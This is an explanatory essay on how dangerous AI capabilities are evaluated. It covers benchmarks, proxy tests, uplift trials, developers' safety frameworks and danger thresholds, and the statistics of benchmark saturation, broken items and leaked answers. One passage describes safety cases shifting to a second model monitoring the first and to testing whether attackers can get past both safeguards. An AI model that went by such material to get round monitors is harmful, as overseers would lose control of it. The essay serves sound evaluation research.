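# Is AI progress outrunning our ability to measure it? Thresholds not yet reached and thresholds that cannot be relied on

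## Benchmarks, danger thresholds and the pattern to be explained

AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Developers, governments and independent researchers all do it. Much of the work compares models, for example on which writes better code or makes fewer mistakes in mathematics. A smaller and younger part of the field tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon or whether it could break into computer networks on its own.

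Over the past few years, new models have kept getting top scores on tests designed to be hard. Yet their developers often report that the models have not reached a dangerous level of ability, or that nobody can show whether they have.

### Scores and capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA, a typical benchmark, consists of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer just by searching the web, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to run and their results are easy to put in a table, which probably explains much of their popularity.

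A capability is what a model can do when properly prompted and equipped, and any one test score can overstate or understate it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer on AI safety policy, describes both errors. A model that looks weak in testing may prove strong with a different prompt, further training or more tools. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, but they can fall short. On the public history page of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists some early evaluations that lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, though the company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A test can overstate a model's capability when the model has seen similar tasks in training, because it then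 scores well from memory and may fail on an unfamiliar version.

In a test for danger, the underestimate is the worse mistake, because a low score that comes from careless testing looks exactly like safety.

### Proxy tests and uplift

The most direct way to find out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon would be to let people try. The Carnegie Endowment sketches the ideal experiment, in which researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise and tell them to produce and release a particular chemical or biological weapon. Everyone would have basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, and one group would also have the AI model. The researchers would then compare how many people succeeded in each group.

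The gap between the groups is the model's uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other means available to them. If 30 people in 100 succeed with the model and 20 in 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model can be very good at a task and still give little uplift if people can already do it with a textbook.

Nobody can run that experiment, most obviously because a successful participant would have released a weapon, so testers use substitutes. The closest is laboratory work with a harmless material that poses similar difficulties to the dangerous one, but this is expensive and slow. Researchers can also have a human expert take the AI's place in a chat channel. This doesn't test a model, but it shows where in the process a beginner most needs help, and the transcripts can supply questions for quicker tests. According to the Carnegie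 Endowment, the most common approach in 2024 was simply to ask the model questions about chemistry or biology and compare its performance with people's.

Such a question set is a proxy test, a quick and safe substitute for testing a dangerous ability that nobody can test directly. It is useful because it is easier than the dangerous task. If every model able to coach a weapon-builder could also pass the quiz, then a model that fails the quiz cannot coach a weapon-builder. A pass leaves the question open, since plenty of biology students could pass the quiz and still be no use to a weapon-builder. Even a fail is informative only if the quiz really is easier in the respects that matter and the testers have drawn out the model's best performance.

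### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Its core is an if-then commitment. In the Carnegie Endowment's formulation, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

The "if" is a danger threshold, a stated level of capability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. The "then" is the set of safeguards, which usually address both theft and misuse of the model. To prevent theft, the developer secures the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who obtains them can run the model and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. To limit misuse, the developer restricts what users can get out of the released model, for instance with filters that block dangerous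 questions and answers. Someone has to use tests to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Because the tests are imprecise, some developers bring in the safeguards when results suggest that a model is near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six other companies that had signed up to the commitments of a May 2024 summit in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework in METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

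California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a framework from developers that train the largest models and take in more than $500 million a year. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' trade-press report *New York RAISE Act*. In the European Union, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their AI Act duties by following the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, whose signatories commit to adopting a framework.

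The if-then rule is simple in principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out how it should work by the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The developer picks one measurable indicator of risk and another of how well its controls work. When the risk indicator passes a set value, the control indicator must also reach a set value. A developer that can't meet this requirement should stop.

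The published frameworks are looser than that. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds and only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept them. They scored only the written frameworks, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score.

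Developers also revise these documents. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) split the safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry.

### The recurring sequence

In the early years of these frameworks, developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify releasing their models. Lawrence Chan of METR described the reasoning in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a news article from around the start of 2025. Companies thought that a model that does badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only while models keep failing the tests.

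A regular pattern tends to follow. A developer builds or borrows a test to show that its model is below a danger threshold, and newer models pass it. The developer then reports either that the models have still not reached the threshold or that it can no longer rule out that they have, and turns to a harder test or another kind of evidence. Newer models then catch up with that too.

Suppose a company publishes a framework with a single danger threshold, which a model crosses if it can guide a person with no printing experience to make banknotes that a shop will accept. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must install filters that block all such advice.

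The company can't reasonably ask volunteers to forge money, so it writes a 200-question quiz about inks, paper and presses. Professional printers average 70%. The first model scores 35%, and the company reports that the model is below the threshold, because one that knows far less than a printer is unlikely to guide an amateur through forging money. The argument barely holds for the second model, which scores 64%, and no longer holds for the third, which scores 94%.

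A score so close to the ceiling puts no upper limit on what the model can do, so the quiz no longer gives the company a reason to think that the model can't coach a forger. The company hasn't learned that the model can, because a model may know about ink and still be unable to talk a nervous beginner through a misaligned plate. The company reports that the model has not reached the threshold, but that this has become harder to establish. It then builds a tougher test, in which the model must diagnose faults from photographs of spoiled prints, and the fourth model passes it within six months.

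So the company pays for a trial with people. Sixty beginners try to print a harmless voucher that has the same security features as a banknote. Thirty of them have the fourth model to help and thirty have only the internet. Nine succeed with the model and five without it, an uplift of 13 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the result) runs from about −8 points to +34. The model might slightly hinder beginners, or it might help them enough to be a serious problem. The trial takes eight months, and by the end the company has released a fifth model, which the trial did not test. The company again reports that its models have not reached the threshold.

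Real developers have described much the same problem. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that thresholds set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models had clearly approached some of them, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them, because the science of evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". It also sought better evidence from slower studies, but more powerful models were available by the time those studies finished. The same month, Anthropic reported that its newest model did not cross one threshold, but warned that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

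A developer can end the sequence by declaring a threshold crossed, or by leaving the question unsettled and applying the stricter safeguards anyway, as Anthropic has done in its ambiguous cases. It may also change its argument. Chan told Transformer that once models can do dangerous things, the claim to defend becomes that they can't do them while people are watching very closely. Testing then shifts to whether the model refuses, whether a second model monitoring it detects trouble, and whether a determined attacker can get past both safeguards. Chan thought at the time that the field was "not at all" ready for this.

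### Two readings of "not reached"

On the "not yet reached" reading, the dangerous level of ability is well defined, tests give useful evidence about it, and models are still below it. The "no reliable threshold" reading is that nobody has defined such a level and tested for it well enough for a "not reached" result to be informative.

In the banknote example, if the "not yet reached" reading is right, the company's latest report is good news, and the company can reasonably leave the filters for later. If the "no reliable threshold" reading is right, the company would have published the same report whether or not its model could coach a forger, and anyone reassured by it was mistaken. The report would then be no evidence that the model is safe or dangerous, and readers would have to look for that evidence elsewhere.

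California's SB 53 sets the scale of harm that counts as catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), but it leaves each large developer to define the capability thresholds it will test for. The European code, in the passage that METR reproduces, calls on signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. When developers report that a model has not reached a threshold, officials in both places will therefore be relying on thresholds that the developers defined themselves.

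The ambiguity is also a problem for a worried developer. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made its case weak.

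## The two readings and what each claims

When a developer reports that a model has not reached a danger threshold, it is comparing how capable the model is with how capable it would have to be. Let c stand for the model's capability at the dangerous task and t for the level at which the threshold lies. "Not reached" means that c < t. Nobody can observe c directly, so testers work from a score s, which differs from the capability by some error e:

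s = c + e

The error e is negative when testers fail to draw out the model's best performance, and positive when the model has trained on similar tasks. In the banknote example, c is how well the model can coach a beginner, t is the level at which the beginner's notes pass in a shop, and s is the company's estimate of c from its quiz or trial. A quiz gives a percentage of right answers, which the company has to convert into a measure of coaching ability, and a bad conversion adds to e.

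Treating capability as one number is a simplification. *There is no IQ for AI*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that AI models have no general level of intelligence on which people could set thresholds in advance. Its main evidence was that abilities had arrived in an order nobody expected. For example, a model could write rhyming poetry but still miscount the letters in a word. One commenter replied with a statistical analysis of two leaderboards, the larger covering 1,232 models, and found that a single common factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. Others pointed out that many of those models were variants of the same few originals, which would inflate the figure.

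A danger threshold can remain usable under either outcome, because it concerns one ability and c only has to rank models by that ability. Proxy tests are more vulnerable because they use one ability to estimate another. For example, a quiz about ink is evidence of a model's ability to coach forgers only to the extent that the two abilities rise together.

### What "not yet reached" requires

A report of "not reached" is good evidence that c < t only if three premises hold.

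1. The line has a definite meaning. People who knew everything about the model would agree on whether it had crossed. The premise is false if competent judges with all the facts still return different verdicts. Suppose the fourth model can coach a retired graphic designer through a forgery but not a plumber. If the company's staff can't agree whether that counts as guiding "a person with no printing experience", more testing won't help them.
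2. The test is informative near the line. Models a little above t tend to get different results from models a little below it. Two models with the same score, one of which clearly has the dangerous ability while the other clearly lacks it, would show this premise to be false. So would a trial so small that its result fits both a harmless model and a dangerous one.
3. The result lies below the line by more than the plausible error. A score above the line would falsify this, and so would a second team that gets a much higher score out of the same model with better prompts or tools.

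Readers usually want to conclude also that the model is safe, which requires assuming that little harm happens below t. A developer can be right that c < t and still have set t too high.

The "no reliable threshold" reading denies that the line has a definite meaning or that any available test is informative near it. When the trouble lies in the test, the claim is roughly that

P("not reached" is reported | c < t) ≈ P("not reached" is reported | c ≥ t)

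The formula means that the developer would be about as likely to publish the same report whether the model was above or below the threshold. When the threshold's meaning is unclear, even this formula fails, because "c < t" is then neither true nor false for the model, and the report mostly reflects its author's judgement.

### Four claims inside "no reliable threshold"

Someone who says that no reliable threshold exists may mean that harm rises smoothly, so any line is a convention; that the wording is too vague to apply; that nobody has a validated test for the line; or that developers revise the line whenever models come near it. People often conflate these complaints, but some weaken the case for relying on thresholds much more than others.

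Harm that rises smoothly gives the least support for setting a threshold at any particular point. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is a good comparison. Phillips (2014), in *Official blame for drivers with very low blood alcohol content*, looked for a jump in blame at the limit and found none. According to Global Highways' *US impaired driving study reveals worrying results*, a trade-press summary, the study covered 570,731 fatal collisions in the United States between 1994 and 2011. Investigators were 46% more likely to put the whole blame on a driver with a blood-alcohol level of 0.01% than on the sober driver in the other vehicle, and the blame rose steadily from there up to 0.24%.

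Countries therefore set different drink-driving limits. England, Wales and Northern Ireland allow 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood (0.08%), most of Europe allows 50, Sweden allows 20, and Hungary and a few others allow none, according to the British Medical Association's *One drink, don't drive*. None of these limits is the true one, but police can apply any of them with a breath test, so a limit can satisfy all three premises even if somebody simply chose it.

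If harm rises smoothly, being below the limit doesn't mean being safe. *Study drinking and driving is unsafe at any level* quotes Phillips's complaint that police, judges and the public treat 0.08% as "a sharp, definitive, meaningful boundary". People could easily treat an AI threshold the same way. If harm rises smoothly, more research won't find the right t. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept and defend that choice, and it may make more sense to tighten safeguards in several steps than to introduce them all at one point.

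The boiling point of water is a different sort of line because it marks a real jump in how water behaves, which people cannot change by agreement. At sea level, water in an open pan heats up to about 100 °C and then stays there, turning to steam, until the pan is dry. Even so, the boiling temperature depends on the air pressure, and at an altitude of 2,000 metres it is about 93 °C. Similarly, if a danger threshold marked a real jump of this kind, developers would still have to specify which tools, how much computing and what sort of user it assumed.

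Vague wording is a more serious problem, but only in borderline cases. A tape measure gives a man's height to the millimetre but can't settle whether 1.80 metres is tall. Nobody doubts, though, that a man of 2.10 metres is tall or that one of 1.50 metres isn't. A vague threshold can therefore still support a "not reached" verdict on a model that is far below it, but it no longer gives a clear answer when models get close, which is when people most want one.

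Published thresholds contain plenty of vague wording. Stelling and colleagues quote an Anthropic threshold for the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another for the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated cyberattacks. Neither quantifies "significantly". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often leave it unclear whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, though this can completely change whether a model has reached the threshold. Artificial general intelligence is a similarly vague idea. Even if it means matching humans at most tasks, people can still argue about which tasks and which humans, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes. The remedy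 for vagueness is to specify who gets help, with what task, how much, and compared with what.

However, wording a threshold more precisely doesn't provide a way to test whether it has been reached. If police had only their sense of smell to enforce the 80 mg alcohol limit, they couldn't apply it to most of the drivers they stopped, even though the limit is exact. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in an Anthropic threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold was quite precisely quantified, but the company did not say how it would measure the speed-up.

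By July 2026 the policy set the threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. In November, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, judged that the company had already crossed it. Informed people therefore disagreed even though the definition included a number. The remedy here is validation, meaning research that compares test results with the outcome the test is supposed to predict.

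Revising a threshold is a problem when the revision depends on the result. If a developer looks at the result s and then picks a threshold t above it, "not reached" would be true of any model. But changing a threshold isn't a fault in itself. Most US states had a drink-driving limit of 0.10% in 1999, according to *Preventing Impaired Driving*, and by 2011 *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* reported 0.08% in every state. The limit changed, but drivers knew what it was on any given day.

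Anthropic's record is harder to judge than this. In one revision it split its AI research threshold into two levels, and it also promised to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moves up to a new set of required safeguards. Both are defensible, because a company learns how a threshold should have been written by trying to apply it. But the promise means that Anthropic reconsiders its thresholds just when a model has reached or approached one, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a change comes from learning or from avoidance.

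A threshold can also shift without anyone rewriting it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* points out that most safety frameworks compare a new model with the AI people can already use. Suppose 20% of beginners succeed at some dangerous task without AI, and a company calls a model dangerous if it adds 5 percentage points to what existing models provide. If ten successive models add 4 points each, the success rate rises from 20% to 60% without any model crossing the threshold. To prevent this, the company could always compare new models with people who have no AI. When it deliberately revises a threshold, it could publish its verdicts under both the old and new wording.

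None of the four claims implies any of the others. The drink-driving limit is a convention, but its wording is exact and there is a good instrument for measuring it. "Tall" is vague even though height is easy to measure. The police who rely on smell have an exact limit but no instrument. If a government raised the limit each time a minister failed a breath test, the rule would be worthless despite its exact wording and good instrument. A critic of a danger threshold therefore has to say which complaint applies, because otherwise a developer could spend years validating its tests when the real problem was a vague word like "significantly".

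### Two rival explanations

The models may also have crossed a threshold without anyone declaring it. In that case c ≥ t, but testers underestimated c or had no result they would accept as proof. This could happen with a good threshold and a careless test. It could also happen where no validated test exists, so the "no reliable threshold" reading and an unnoticed crossing can both be true of the same model.

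Anthropic's threshold for AI research may be a current example. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it in plain terms as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

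The opposite possibility is that scores overstate ability. Here e is large and positive, so the model is further below the line than its test results suggest. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, mostly describe rapid and real gains, but also warn that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmark performance in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications. Someone who believes this is mostly what is happening agrees with the "not yet reached" reading that c < t, but interprets rising scores differently. On the "not yet reached" reading, rising scores usually mean that models are getting closer to the line, but if scores overstate ability, they may mean little more than that models are getting better at tests.

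The four explanations lead to different expectations about evidence that goes beyond the original tests:

| Explanation | Model and line | New, realistic tests | Outsiders who see all the evidence | Events outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reached | c < t | Results below the line, and closer to it with each new model | Mostly agree that the model is below | No effects of the kind the threshold describes until a crossing that most people recognise |
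| No reliable threshold | No agreed answer, or no way to find it | Results that people can read either way | Disagree even when they share the evidence | Harm, if it comes, has no clear relation to the declared status |
| Crossed unnoticed | c ≥ t | Results above the line, for models already in use | Conclude that the developer was late | Effects of the kind the threshold describes appear before any declaration |
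| Scores overstate ability | c < t, by more than s suggests | Scores much lower than on the old tests | Rate the model below its scores | Practical effects lag well behind the scores |

### Why the usual pattern settles nothing

This inquiry started from a pattern in which models pass the tests but the developer does not declare the threshold crossed. The table omits that pattern because it would be the same in every row.

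When models pass the tests but the developer doesn't declare that they have crossed the threshold, there are four possible explanations. This evidence is about equally likely under each, so it gives no reason to prefer one. The models may be below the threshold, in which case they should still pass, because testers deliberately chose tasks easier than the dangerous one. The threshold may have no definite meaning or no way to be measured, in which case no result would oblige the developer to declare a crossing, and it may never declare one. The models may have crossed the threshold unnoticed, because the developer considers the tests too easy to prove anything and has no harder ones. Or the models may pass because their training resembled the tests, in which case the developer is right not to infer much from the results.

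Models' earlier failures on these tests were more useful than their passes are now, because the failures made it hard to believe that a model had crossed a threshold unnoticed. Passing is not equally strong evidence that a model has crossed one. In biology, Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", in which the passes support no strong argument that the risk is either low or high.

Declarations are an imperfect guide too. A cautious developer may apply the stricter safeguards while still unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold, while a less cautious one with an identical model may wait for proof. A count of the thresholds companies have declared crossed would therefore partly measure how cautious they are.

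### The best case for "not yet reached"

The argument begins with the claim that danger thresholds describe whole tasks that people would recognise. For example, a beginner trying to counterfeit money either produces usable banknotes or doesn't. The wording may leave borderline cases unclear, but this matters little for a model that is well short of the threshold.

Another claim is that the tests models pass mostly cover pieces of the task. Suppose that forging a note takes 20 steps and that a model's advice gets a beginner through any one step 90% of the time. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the beginner's chance of finishing is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A model can therefore do very well on questions about single steps while most of the people it coaches still fail. This is a good reason to expect models to pass such tests long before they pose a real danger.

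The last premise is that models fall short when people look at the whole task. Together, the three premises imply that models are still below the threshold and explain why their scores are high anyway.

The last premise is the weak one, because it needs results from whole tasks and there are few of these for current models. Anthropic supported an extensive trial with real laboratory work and called the results ambiguous. By the same arithmetic, small gains at each step also greatly raise the chance of finishing the task. If a beginner can try each step twice, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 12% to about 82%. A better model that raises the success rate per step by the same amount has the same effect. On a quiz, this is a gain of nine points near the top of the scale,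 which a company could easily put down to noise. So even someone who accepts that models were below the threshold last year should be careful about assuming that they still are.

A different objection concerns where the threshold is set. Anthropic's case in its February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of its staff about whether AI could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get, and that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The danger could therefore arrive even if the staff are right that the model can't replace a researcher.

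### The best case for "no reliable threshold"

The opposing argument is that a finding of "not reached" requires both a clear definition and a reliable test, and nearly every threshold lacks at least one of them. Most published thresholds don't specify closely enough what help the model gives, to whom, and compared with what for two honest assessors to be sure of agreeing. Where a developer has written a more exact threshold, the test for it is missing or unproven, and for weapons nobody can prove the test directly.

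The next evidence for this argument is that even well-placed people have had trouble applying the thresholds. Anthropic wrote its own definitions and had full access to its own models, yet it couldn't always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. METR, which had much more access to the company than outsiders normally get, wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence it saw had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. If the people with the most information can't apply a threshold, a public statement that a model is below it can't be worth very much.

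This is a strong argument about the present, but it may prove less than it seems to. Any threshold is hard to apply to a case close to it. A breath test that reads 0.079% leaves doubt about whether the driver is over the limit, but nobody concludes that the limit is meaningless. If the threshold were sound and the models had come near it, we would expect careful people to reach different verdicts, and Anthropic does say that its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds.

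It should become easier to tell the two possibilities apart as models improve. Models that are merely close to a good threshold will move past it, and the assessors who disagreed about earlier models should come to agree about later ones. If they are just as divided over models that are several generations more capable, closeness to the threshold can no longer be the reason, and the problem must be the threshold or the tests.

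## How a test stops measuring

A benchmark can separate two models only if it contains questions that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are all too weak to answer the questions, or all strong enough to answer them, their scores bunch together and don't show the differences between them.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses this idea to combine around 40 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, much as chess sites rate both players and puzzles. As capability rises, the score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near the bottom, climbs through the middle and flattens near 100%. Because models improve quickly, they don't spend long on the climbing part.

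### From capability to score

The usual formula for this curve comes from educational testing:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − b)))

Here p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, c is the model's capability at what the question tests, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply p rises as c passes b. When c equals b, p is 0.5.

Suppose every question on a test has the same difficulty, b, and a slope of 1. A model at b gets 50% of the questions right, a model one unit above b gets 73%, two units above 88%, four units above 98.2% and five units above 99.3%. The first unit of improvement therefore adds 23 points to the score, while the fifth adds about one. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve, and guessing gets some multiple-choice answers right, but scores still level off near 100%.

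The formula also shows how much an answer reveals about c. Near any point on the curve, raising c by a small amount raises p by a·p(1 − p) times that amount. But a single answer is partly luck, and the variance of a right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in an answer as the square of the curve's steepness divided by this variance:

information per question = [a·p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a²p(1 − p)

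This is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. Information from separate questions adds up, so for n questions the standard error of the estimate of c (roughly, its typical size of error) is

SE = 1 / √(n·a²·p(1 − p))

A test of 100 questions, each with a slope of 1, provides 25 units of information about a model that scores 50%, and the standard error of the model's estimated ability is 0.2. For a model that scores 98%, the same test provides 1.96 units, and the standard error is about 0.71. To measure the stronger model as precisely as the weaker one, testers would need nearly 1,300 questions of the same difficulty, or about 100 questions hard enough that the stronger model scores about 50%.

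A steeper slope makes a test more precise but shortens the time it stays useful. Doubling the slope, a, from 1 to 2 quadruples the information at the midpoint. Models' scores then rise from 12% to 88% over two units of capability instead of four.

### The missing upper limit

Near a perfect score, the standard error understates the problem because the uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it. If a model gets 98 of the 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its capability runs from about 2.6 to 6.0 units above b. If it gets all 100 right, a tester can be 95% confident that it is at least 3.5 units above b, but the result gives no upper limit. Models ten and fifty units above b would both almost certainly get a perfect score.

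For many purposes, a lower limit on a model's capability, c, is enough. A firm that wants a model to do its bookkeeping only needs to know that the model is good enough. But to show that a model is below a danger threshold, t (c < t), a developer needs an upper limit on c.

Suppose the threshold lies five units above b, and that the test and the dangerous task draw on the same ability. If a model gets 50 questions right, the upper limit on its estimated ability is about 0.4 units above b, so it is clearly below the threshold. A model that gets 98 right might be above it. After a perfect score, the test can't rule out any higher level of ability. A score of zero gives an upper limit but no lower one.

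OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's new model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model's predecessor scored 78.5%. On a newer set of flaws, from June to August 2026, the new model scored 39.0% and its predecessor scored 5.5%. Neither model came close to the maximum on the newer set, so the maximum did not limit the measured gap between them. OpenAI built the newer set partly because the older flaws might have appeared in models' training data, so the lower scores could reflect harder tasks, less familiar ones or both.

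### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation. It defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed on it. When the top models score about the same but well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

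To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. They call the result R and define the saturation index as exp(−R²), which is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as R grows. They treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, giving an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points, giving an index of 0.22.

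By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) were saturated. Akhtar and colleagues then compared the index with 14 properties of the benchmarks, including their age, the number of questions, who wrote the questions and whether the test data were public. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers analysed the properties together, age and the number of questions predicted saturation most consistently.

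Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test data hidden brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because developers can optimise for a familiar kind of question without seeing the actual questions. But only four benchmarks kept their test data hidden, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The evidence for expert curation isn't conclusive either, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average.

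The figure of 29 also depends on a choice about sample size. The researchers treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. When they counted every question instead, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same band of saturation. Counting every question in the same formula would lower MATH-500's index from 0.92 to about 0.14. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

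For safety, a bigger limitation is that the index measures only how tightly the top models' scores cluster. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. It ranks those models poorly, but it can still put an upper limit on what they can do. So when the researchers collected their data, probably fewer than 29 benchmarks had lost the ability to set such a limit.

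Saturation can also be good news. If a test is valid and covers the whole task, near-perfect scores mean that models can do the task.

### Broken questions and leaked answers

Under the S-shaped curve, a strong enough model would get every question right. That isn't true if the answer key is wrong or the instructions leave out something the marking requires. Suppose 10 of 100 questions are broken like this. A model five units above b gets nearly all of the other 90 right and scores about 89%. Reading that score off the curve, without allowing for the broken questions, would place the model only about 2.1 units above b.

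The banknote company's third model missed 12 of the 200 questions on its quiz. Strictly speaking, those mistakes put an upper limit on its knowledge of printing. But if all 12 questions were faulty, the model would have answered every sound question correctly, and the quiz would no longer show a limit. When a model scores close to the maximum, the evidence for a limit can depend on a few questions that nobody has checked recently.

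Leaked answers, by contrast, raise the score. A model three units above b would normally get about 95 of 100 questions right, but if it saw the answers to the other five in training, it could score 100. A rise in the last few per cent may then come from memorised answers, with little or no gain in capability.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents both problems in one benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real coding tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. By February 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limits or flaws in the tasks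 explained the slowdown.

Engineers examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. Often the hidden tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one test required a function with a particular name, so a working fix that used another name failed.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only about three points above the 80.9% that models had already reached. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included the setting that the hidden tests required, apparently recalled from the project's release notes.

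OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce original fixes or specific wording from some of the problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the successor's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

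If a broken task were always impossible, no model could score much above 70% on SWE-bench Pro. A score of 80.3% therefore means that models were passing some of the broken tasks. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes. Engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. On other tasks, models may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered it. Because flaws can raise or lower scores, it is unclear whether the benchmark overstates or understates models' ability overall. This matters for danger thresholds because OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its safety framework, and it acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

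Tests that experts write and keep private can still contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and that Epoch AI mostly keeps private. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* assumed a cautious error rate of 10% when estimating how many problems were beyond the models of the time. But according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Some of the problems that looked too hard for models in 2025 probably went unsolved because they contained errors. A summary by the aggregator backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that scores rose after the correction but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

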